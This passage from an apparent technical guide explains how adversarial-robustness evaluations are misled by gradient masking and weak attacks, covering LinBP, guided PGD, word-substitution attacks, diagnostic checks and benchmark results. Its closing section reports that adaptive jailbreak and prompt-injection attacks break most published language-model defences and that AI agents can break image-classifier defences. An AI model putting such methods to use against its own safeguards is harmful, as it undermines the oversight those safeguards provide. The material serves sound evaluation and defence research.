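An approximate gradient can also make an attack transfer better. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2020) introduced linear backpropagation (LinBP), which runs the source network forwards as usual but changes the backward pass. A ReLU unit that is switched off normally blocks the gradient, but LinBP lets the gradient through such units in the later layers.

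Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score

$$f(x) = 3\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 4x_2)$$

from the point $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the second unit is off. The true gradient is $(3, 3)$, so FGSM raises both inputs. LinBP adds the second unit's contribution and gets $(5, -5)$, so it raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$. With a step of 0.5, the true gradient does better, raising the score to 6 compared with 5. With a step of 1, LinBP wins by 10 to 9, because the second unit now contributes 7 to the score instead of 2.

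Something similar seems to happen in real networks. With perturbations of up to 0.03, FGSM fooled a CIFAR-10 VGG-19 on 66.68% of images using the true gradient and 92.50% using LinBP. Guo and colleagues explain this by treating LinBP as a form of BPDA. As with BPDA, the approximation works best when used only on the backward pass. FGSM examples from VGG-19 fooled a separate wide ResNet 39.52% of the time with the ordinary gradient and 55.64% with LinBP. When the ReLUs that LinBP skips on the backward pass were also removed from the forward pass, without further training, the rate was only 28.70%.

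On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as the source and an iterative form of FGSM. At a budget of 0.05, LinBP raised the average success rate on five other networks from 38.64% to 75.53%. This was a leading result in 2020, but newer attacks do much better. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested over a hundred transferred attacks under common conditions. Its published averages include the source network, where attacks succeed easily. The averages below exclude it and cover the other twelve models, five of them defended, for a ResNet-50 source and a budget of 16/255.

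| Attack | What it changes | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Adds momentum to iterative FGSM | 33.1% |
| LinBP | Ignores some ReLUs on the backward pass | 42.1% |
| DRA | Fine-tunes the source so that its gradients follow the data distribution | 85.8% |
| OPS | Uses gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed inputs | 90.4% |

The benchmark also showed that many papers had compared their attacks with weak or unsuitable baselines, and that several newer methods were worse than older ones. Defended models remain difficult to attack with transferred examples. An adversarially trained network misclassified 41.3% of LinBP's examples, barely more than the 39.7% for plain iterative FGSM, and even OPS reached only 60.9%. The failure of a transferred attack on such a network is therefore weak evidence that the network's own gradients are sound.

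### Guided PGD and label smoothing

A second network can also guide an attack as the attack runs on the target. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) developed this approach in *Guidance Through Surrogate* after finding that label smoothing (training towards less confident answers) can mask gradients. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.75, the target probability is 0.25 for the correct class and about 0.083 for each of the others. A network that reproduces these probabilities has a margin of only about 1.1.

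To isolate the effect of label smoothing, they trained a ResNet-18 on one-step attacks from large random starts. Its accuracy under PGD was 0% without smoothing and rose to about 75% as they increased the smoothing factor to 0.75. They argue that smoothed labels flatten the loss close to the training data, while adversarial examples remain a little further away. Smoothing alone is probably not enough to cause this, since most of the effect disappeared when the training attack had ten steps.

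Guided PGD, an attack by Naseer and colleagues, needs a surrogate with usable gradients, such as a network trained only on clean images. Each step runs the current image through both networks and maximises a loss with two terms. The first increases as the target's logits align with the surrogate's and move away from the target's own logits on the original image. The second is a cross-entropy computed from the product of the two networks' logits, after dividing the target's logits by their norm. The gradient therefore passes through both networks, but the attack succeeds only if the target misclassifies the image. Naseer and colleagues found this stronger than transferring finished adversarial examples from the surrogate, because those contain patterns specific to it.

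The table compares 100 steps of ordinary PGD with 50 steps of the guided attack at a budget of 8/255. Feature scattering is a published defence that used label smoothing, and all the networks here were trained with it.

| Training method | Dataset | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | Guided PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46.8% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| Feature scattering | CIFAR-10 | 68.6% | 60.6% | 40.9% |
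| One-step training with large random starts | CIFAR-10 | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Feature scattering | CIFAR-100 | 42.0% | 24.6% | 1.1% |

The guided attack makes little difference to the first network, which shows no sign of masking, and a huge difference to the others. Its advantage over AutoAttack's components is much smaller. FAB alone left the second row's defence with 40.84% accuracy, and APGD with DLR left the last with 3.0%. Guidance was more useful when the defence also added random noise to each input. FAB and Square Attack then failed on their own but worked again when guided by the surrogate.

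### Ranking word substitutions

Attacks on text classifiers need the same division of labour, because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount. The classifier represents each word as a vector, called an embedding, and has a loss gradient with respect to that vector. If a word with embedding $e$ gives way to one with embedding $e'$, the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

$$(e' - e)\cdot\nabla_e L$$

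HotFlip, a 2017 attack, ranks substitutions this way. It mainly changed individual characters, but the formula also works for words. One backward pass gives the gradient at every position, so for a 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, an attacker can rank about 600,000 single substitutions without running the classifier on each.

Suppose the gradient is $(2, -1)$ and the current word's embedding is $(0.5, 0.2)$. A candidate at $(0.9, 0.1)$ has a predicted gain of $0.4 \times 2 + 0.1 = 0.9$, and one at $(0.6, -0.4)$ has a predicted gain of 0.8. The true order could easily be the reverse, since both replacements are jumps and the loss may curve between the embeddings. An attacker could reduce this linearisation error in an image by taking a shorter step, but there may be no word between the current one and the candidate.

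The attacker therefore keeps a shortlist, perhaps the best 50 substitutions, and runs the real classifier on each changed sentence. If the evaluator instead counted a success whenever the predicted gain was large enough, the score would be for an input-linearised model, with the errors already described for images. Even when the real classifier changes its answer, someone has to check that the new sentence means the same as the old one, because replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review should change the answer.

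## How to detect a misleading evaluation

When a model stays accurate under attack, a few extra runs that need little compute can often show whether the attack was too weak. They check for results that should not occur if the attack is working properly.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five such results:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack searches the same box with more gradients, so it should do at least as well. If it doesn't, it has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
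- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows, and has the gradients too.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited. With no limit, an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 points.
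- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate. The larger box contains the smaller one and many more images besides.

The thermometer encoding paper included the second sign in its own results. Its white-box attack left the adversarially trained version with 80% accuracy, while examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network left it with 67%. Its true accuracy under attack was therefore at most 67%.

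A warning sign is much stronger evidence that an evaluation is misleading than its absence is that the evaluation is sound. In the earlier cubic example, random sampling finds an adversarial point almost at once because the box has only one pixel and about 7% of its points fool the network. If an attack needed 100 pixels to land in such a range independently, a random point would succeed with probability about $10^{-117}$.

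### Measuring how far the gradients mislead

The signs mostly show whether a network masks its gradients, not how much. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tried to measure the degree of masking on 25 CIFAR-10 networks, 11 of them from published defences. Gomes first decided which networks masked their gradients, using some of the signs above as well as a large gap between accuracy under FGSM and under stronger attacks.

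The original signs and the extra one together flagged six networks. Four came from simple training methods: two kinds of one-step training at 16/255, an FGSM run at 8/255 that had suffered catastrophic overfitting, and training with clipped weight gradients. The other two were published defences, adversarial interpolation and feature scattering. The extra sign was needed for the network trained with clipped gradients, which looked normal on the original signs because PGD did better on it than FGSM or a black-box attack, and an unlimited budget reduced its accuracy to zero. Yet PGD at 8/255 left it with 11.5% accuracy, while AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero.

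Gomes then tested five metrics. The two that worked best measure whether gradient directions stay consistent. One is the average cosine between the changes that FGSM and PGD make to the same image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos(\delta_{\text{FGSM}},\,\delta_{\text{PGD}})\right]$$

The other, PGD collinearity, compares the changes $p^{(i)}$ from consecutive iterations of a PGD attack with $I$ iterations:

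$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{i=1}^{I-1}\cos\left(p^{(i)},\,p^{(i+1)}\right)\right]$$

A low value means that PGD keeps changing direction. The table also gives the linearisation error of the predicted class's logit, as a multiple of the logit's true value. All attacks in the table have a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD cosine | PGD collinearity | Linearisation error |
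|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.85 |
| PGD training, 8/255 | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| FGSM training, 8/255, after collapse | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 3.37 |
| FGSM training, 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 11.28 |
| Clipped weight gradients | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 4.63 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.97 |
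| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.01 |

The nine published defences that Gomes did not flag had cosines between 0.65 and 0.77 and linearisation errors below 0.7, so the two metrics clearly separate them from the two flagged defences. The metrics also require much less computation than AutoAttack.

A low cosine shows that one attack step is a poor guide to many steps, which is a problem only if the many steps also fail. PGD fools the undefended network on every image, yet its cosine is as low as the collapsed network's. Gomes warns that the values depend on the architecture, so an evaluator needs a robust network of the same design for comparison.

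A high cosine can also be misleading, because the metric uses PGD as its reference. In the cubic example, FGSM and PGD both move right from the image, so their cosine is 1, but all the adversarial examples are on the left. The linearisation error would reveal the problem here.

The other two metrics were less useful. The average gradient norm was high for most of the flagged networks, but a staircase function or a saturated softmax would make it nearly zero. The remaining metric compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at the nearest adversarial example DeepFool can find. The network trained with FGSM at 16/255 scored 0.79 on this metric, higher than most of the sound published defences.

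### Debugging the attack itself

An attack may also be weak because of a fault in the attack itself. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposed six automatic checks for such faults and a fix for each.

| Check | When it raises an alarm | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is zero or the computation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at random points very close to the image | EOT |
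| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later point that isn't one | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving at the end | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The change fools the surrogate but not the target | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

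One test for incomplete optimisation divides the improvement over the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole run, and flags the attack if this share reaches 1%. For example, if an attack that minimises its loss goes from 2.00 to 0.50, and was at 0.53 ten steps before the end, the share is $0.03/1.50 = 2\%$, so the attack should have run for longer.

The PGD versions in the four most popular attack libraries had a fault called silent success, in which they returned the last point they reached even if an earlier one had fooled the model. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails. This is harmless in a native attack, but in a transfer test the evaluator ends up scoring unaltered images.

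Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven defences, using 100 test images for each.

| Defence | Alarms on the original attack | Accuracy before fixes | Accuracy after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
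| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| A detector of adversarial examples | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

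The controls were PGD attacks on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. Accuracy under attack was 0% and 48% respectively, and neither control triggered a warning. In the JPEG row, the network used to craft the attack differed from the one being evaluated. The original evaluators had removed the compression step, attacked the network without it, and then tested the resulting images on the full network. On 78% of images, the perturbation fooled the network without compression but not the full one.

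The checks can also raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues found unconstrained failure on six recent robust models, where APGD with no budget failed on between two and ten of the ten images tested. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable, which seems too strong. When Gomes ran ordinary PGD with no budget on one of the six, a network by Carmon et al., accuracy fell to 0%. At least in that case, the alarm probably had more to do with how APGD behaves without a budget than with the network's gradients. Pintor and colleagues also stress that an evaluation that raises no alarms may still be unreliable, just as software that passes its tests may still have bugs.

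When an attack finds no adversarial example, nobody knows whether one exists. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) therefore tests the attack on a problem with a known solution. The test keeps the network's feature extractor and fits a new two-class output layer around each image so that an adversarial example exists within the budget. It then compares the attack's success rate with that of random guessing. An attack that fails this test is too weak to evaluate the original model. One that passes may still be too weak, because the original problem may be harder.

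### A random ensemble that defeats AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines gradient attacks with the gradient-free Square Attack, so a defence that stops only one kind should still fail. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) reports a simple way to stop both kinds.

They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. They trained only this front end, using adversarial examples and a tiny learning rate, for one epoch or less. The front end is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which normally helps gradients flow. It barely changes the image, yet it masks the gradients almost completely. They then built ensembles of three such models, which select one member at random for each query. The table shows accuracy for ResNet-18 classifiers on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. In these tests,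 BPDA bypasses the front end on the backward pass.

| Model | Clean | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
| One classifier with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random ensemble of three | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
| Random ensemble of three with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD but not Square Attack. Randomness disrupts Square Attack, which compares scores that may now come from different ensemble members, but it doesn't stop PGD. An ensemble that combines the front end with randomness resists both attacks but has almost no real robustness.

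The most extreme result came from an ensemble of adversarially trained classifiers (budget 2/255) with front ends. It kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack's version for randomised models, even with Square Attack added. The best entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, had 71.1%. The ensemble's accuracy fell to 18.2% when Boytsov and colleagues computed the perturbations on the classifiers without their front ends and then applied them to the full ensemble.

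Comparing Square Attack with the gradient attacks would have given a clear warning for a single front-end model, which kept 41.0% accuracy under Square Attack and 92.4% under the gradient attacks. The difference was much smaller for the ensemble (90.8% and 92.4%). A sweep over budgets was more informative, since the accuracy of front-end models stayed above zero even at $\varepsilon = 1$, where the attacker may set every pixel to any value.

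AutoAttack is not always weak against random ensembles. On ensembles of three different architectures without front ends, it left slightly lower accuracy than the average of PGD attacks on the individual members. When AutoAttack detects a randomised model, it prints a warning and recommends its randomised version, which contains only gradient attacks. An evaluator who follows this advice leaves out Square Attack, the component most likely to expose masking.

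### Transferred attacks on test-time defences

Test-time defences modify the image or the network during classification, and are usually added to an existing robust network. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) used nine attacks to test three such defences and a new one of their own. Six of the attacks were transferred from the base network, which is the same network without the test-time defence.

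One of the defences, CAAA, shifts each input in the direction that makes the network more confident in its first guess. On a ResNet-18 base, AutoAttack gave these accuracies:

| Changes computed on | Scored on the base network | Scored with CAAA |
|---|---|---|
| Base network | 52.50% | 52.51% |
| Base network with CAAA | Not reported | 75.51% |

The transferred attack shows that CAAA adds nothing, but an evaluator who ran only the native attack would have credited it with 23 points of extra robustness.

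The black-box results also point to masking, though less clearly. RayS, which uses only the predicted class, left CAAA with 60.14% accuracy. Another defence, SODEF, had 64.11% under AutoAttack and 59.54% under Square Attack. (The paper's text swaps the two defences, but its tables are clear.) The SODEF result is odd because AutoAttack includes Square Attack and counts an image as broken if any component succeeds. The separate Square Attack run must have differed, perhaps in its settings or in the model, whose clean accuracy also differs slightly between the tables. Running AutoAttack with more steps and restarts gave better evidence, lowering SODEF's accuracy by another 9 points.

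The same experiments show how much it can matter that AutoAttack returns unaltered images when it fails to fool the base network. On a third defence, Hedge Defense, transferred AutoAttack left 61.24% accuracy. A transferred version of targeted APGD that always returned its highest-loss point left 52.67%, although targeted APGD is one of AutoAttack's components. Images close to a decision boundary often fool a test-time defence even if they did not fool the base network, and AutoAttack discards them.

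Kulkarni and Weng's own defence gained 2.3 points over the same base under AutoAttack, but just 0.9 points when an image counted as correct only if all nine attacks failed on it. A tenth attack that fooled the defence on one more image in a hundred would cancel the 0.9-point gain.

### A grid for surrogates

The CAAA table is a small grid of source models against scoring models, and a larger grid can diagnose an evaluation that uses a linearised surrogate. The evaluator computes changes to the images with the gradients of the network, the surrogate and a third model, such as an undefended network trained separately. The evaluator should save the highest-loss point from each attack, score every saved point on both the network and the surrogate, and run a black-box attack directly on each model. Using only images that both models classify correctly makes the columns comparable.

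The accuracies below are invented to illustrate a mismatch between source and scoring models.

| Source of the changes | Scored on the network | Scored on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Network's gradients | 2% | 71% |
| Surrogate's gradients | 64% | 5% |
| Third model's gradients | 35% | 48% |
| Black-box attack on the scoring model | 9% | 12% |

Both models are easy to fool using their own gradients, so neither is robust or has masked gradients. The 71% shows only that changes computed from the network's gradients transfer badly to the surrogate.

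If the attack using the surrogate's own gradients had left 70% accuracy instead of 5%, and the black-box attack had still left 12%, we would conclude that the surrogate masks its gradients. A similar gap in the network's column would mean that the network masks its gradients.

Coding errors often produce impossible results. For example, accuracy at a budget of zero may differ from clean accuracy, or the saved files may give a different score from the attack's log. If accuracy under a transferred attack exactly equals clean accuracy, the evaluator should check whether the files contain unaltered images. For an input-linearised model with two classes, no change within the budget can bring the margin below $m(x) - \varepsilon\|g\|_1$, so if a saved change does, it exceeds the budget or the code is wrong.

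The surrogate may really be robust if every figure in its column is close to 100%. For an input-linearised model, the formula for the worst margin can confirm this. For a tangent model there is usually no such formula, so the evaluator knows only that several attacks failed. That evidence is much more convincing if some of the attacks do not use gradients, as with the centred tangent models in the case study.

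#### The linearisation error at the attacked point

The evaluator should measure the gap between the two models at the changed image, since the gap can be small at the original. In the earlier example with one weight and two inputs, the network and the full tangent model differ by $16x_1$. At the original input the difference is 1.6, and both models are right. The network's attack moves $x_1$ from 0.1 to −0.3, where the size of the difference is 4.8 and the models disagree about the class.

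This error is easiest to interpret when compared with the surrogate's remaining margin. In the quadratic example, the surrogate has a margin of 0.2 at the attacked point and the error is 0.5, so the network could be wrong there even though the surrogate is right. An error of 0.05 would have meant that the network was also right at that point, but the error could still have been larger elsewhere in the box.

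#### A sweep over budgets

Repeating the grid at many values of the budget $\varepsilon$ helps separate the causes of a gap between the network and its input-linearised model. The two have the same output and gradient at the original image, so for a smooth network any gap should disappear as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In the quadratic example the error is $2\varepsilon^2$, which is 0.5 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 0.005 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. A gap that persists at very small $\varepsilon$ suggests a coding fault.

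A persistent gap can be genuine for a tangent model, because the model's input gradient may differ from the network's even at the original image. In the two-input example, the network's attack raises the tangent model's output by $6\varepsilon$ at every budget.

At the largest budgets in the sweep, accuracy should fall to zero if the model is an ordinary classifier that gives different labels to different images. But an input-linearised model is built separately for each image and may be nearly flat, so it can keep the same label over the whole range of pixel values. In that case, the failure of an unlimited attack is not evidence of masking.

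#### What a proof can add

No pattern in the grid certifies that the network is robust. The surrogate's column describes a different function, and the network's column contains only upper bounds on robust accuracy, found by attacks. A certified bound provides the lower limit. If a proof covers 40% of test images and the best attack leaves 55% accuracy, the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%, and a better attack or a tighter proof can narrow that range.

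Proofs can also expose bugs. If an attack succeeds within the budget on a certified image, either the attack code or the certificate is wrong. But Boytsov and colleagues note that provable defences have limited applicability, so evaluators have to rely on attacks for most networks.

### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Published evaluations still overstate robustness. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later work showed to be ineffective. They name masked and obfuscated gradients as the most common reasons for wrong claims of robustness.

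One benchmark measures whether AI agents can break defences against adversarial examples without help. It contains 51 implementations from research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent breaks a defence if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half of its clean value. The best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 implementations.

The agent's failure to break the other 40 defences is not evidence that they are robust. It could not get 20 of them running in a usable form, and could not make another 9 differentiable. For 9 more it got a gradient, but the gradient was useless as an attack direction. On the last 2, FGSM worked but PGD did not. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix. These results are from March 2025 and today's models are far more capable, so the 11 successes are probably a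 poor guide to what agents can break now. The benchmark may also contain simplified or badly tuned versions of some defences, so a successful attack there may not mean that the original defence is broken.

The same problem now also occurs in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce forbidden content, while in a prompt injection, the model follows instructions contained in text from a third party. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate was above 90% for most of the defences.

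Many of the original tests used a fixed list of known attacks. Two defences that add instructions to the prompt allowed as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks to succeed, but over 95% of adaptive ones. For a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Most of these defences had not masked gradients but had been tuned to old attacks, much as the adversarially trained thermometer network had been tuned to its designers' weak attack.

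Automated attacks on text are less reliable than PGD is on images. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded every time. An evaluator who used only the search would have overestimated robustness on those tests. Nasr and colleagues also found that the automatic classifiers often used to judge whether an attack worked can be fooled, so they checked their successes by hand. They write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

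Attacks keep getting stronger, so a defence tested only on older ones may look more robust than it is. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents searching for new white-box attacks on language models found some that outperform more than 30 existing methods. *APEX* (2026), a defence for AI agents, reports a 0% attack success rate on two benchmarks under adaptive attacks. On a third benchmark, its developers tried an automated attack but left it out of the adaptive results because it did little better than the original attacks. They acknowledge that a broader evaluation would need stronger attacks.
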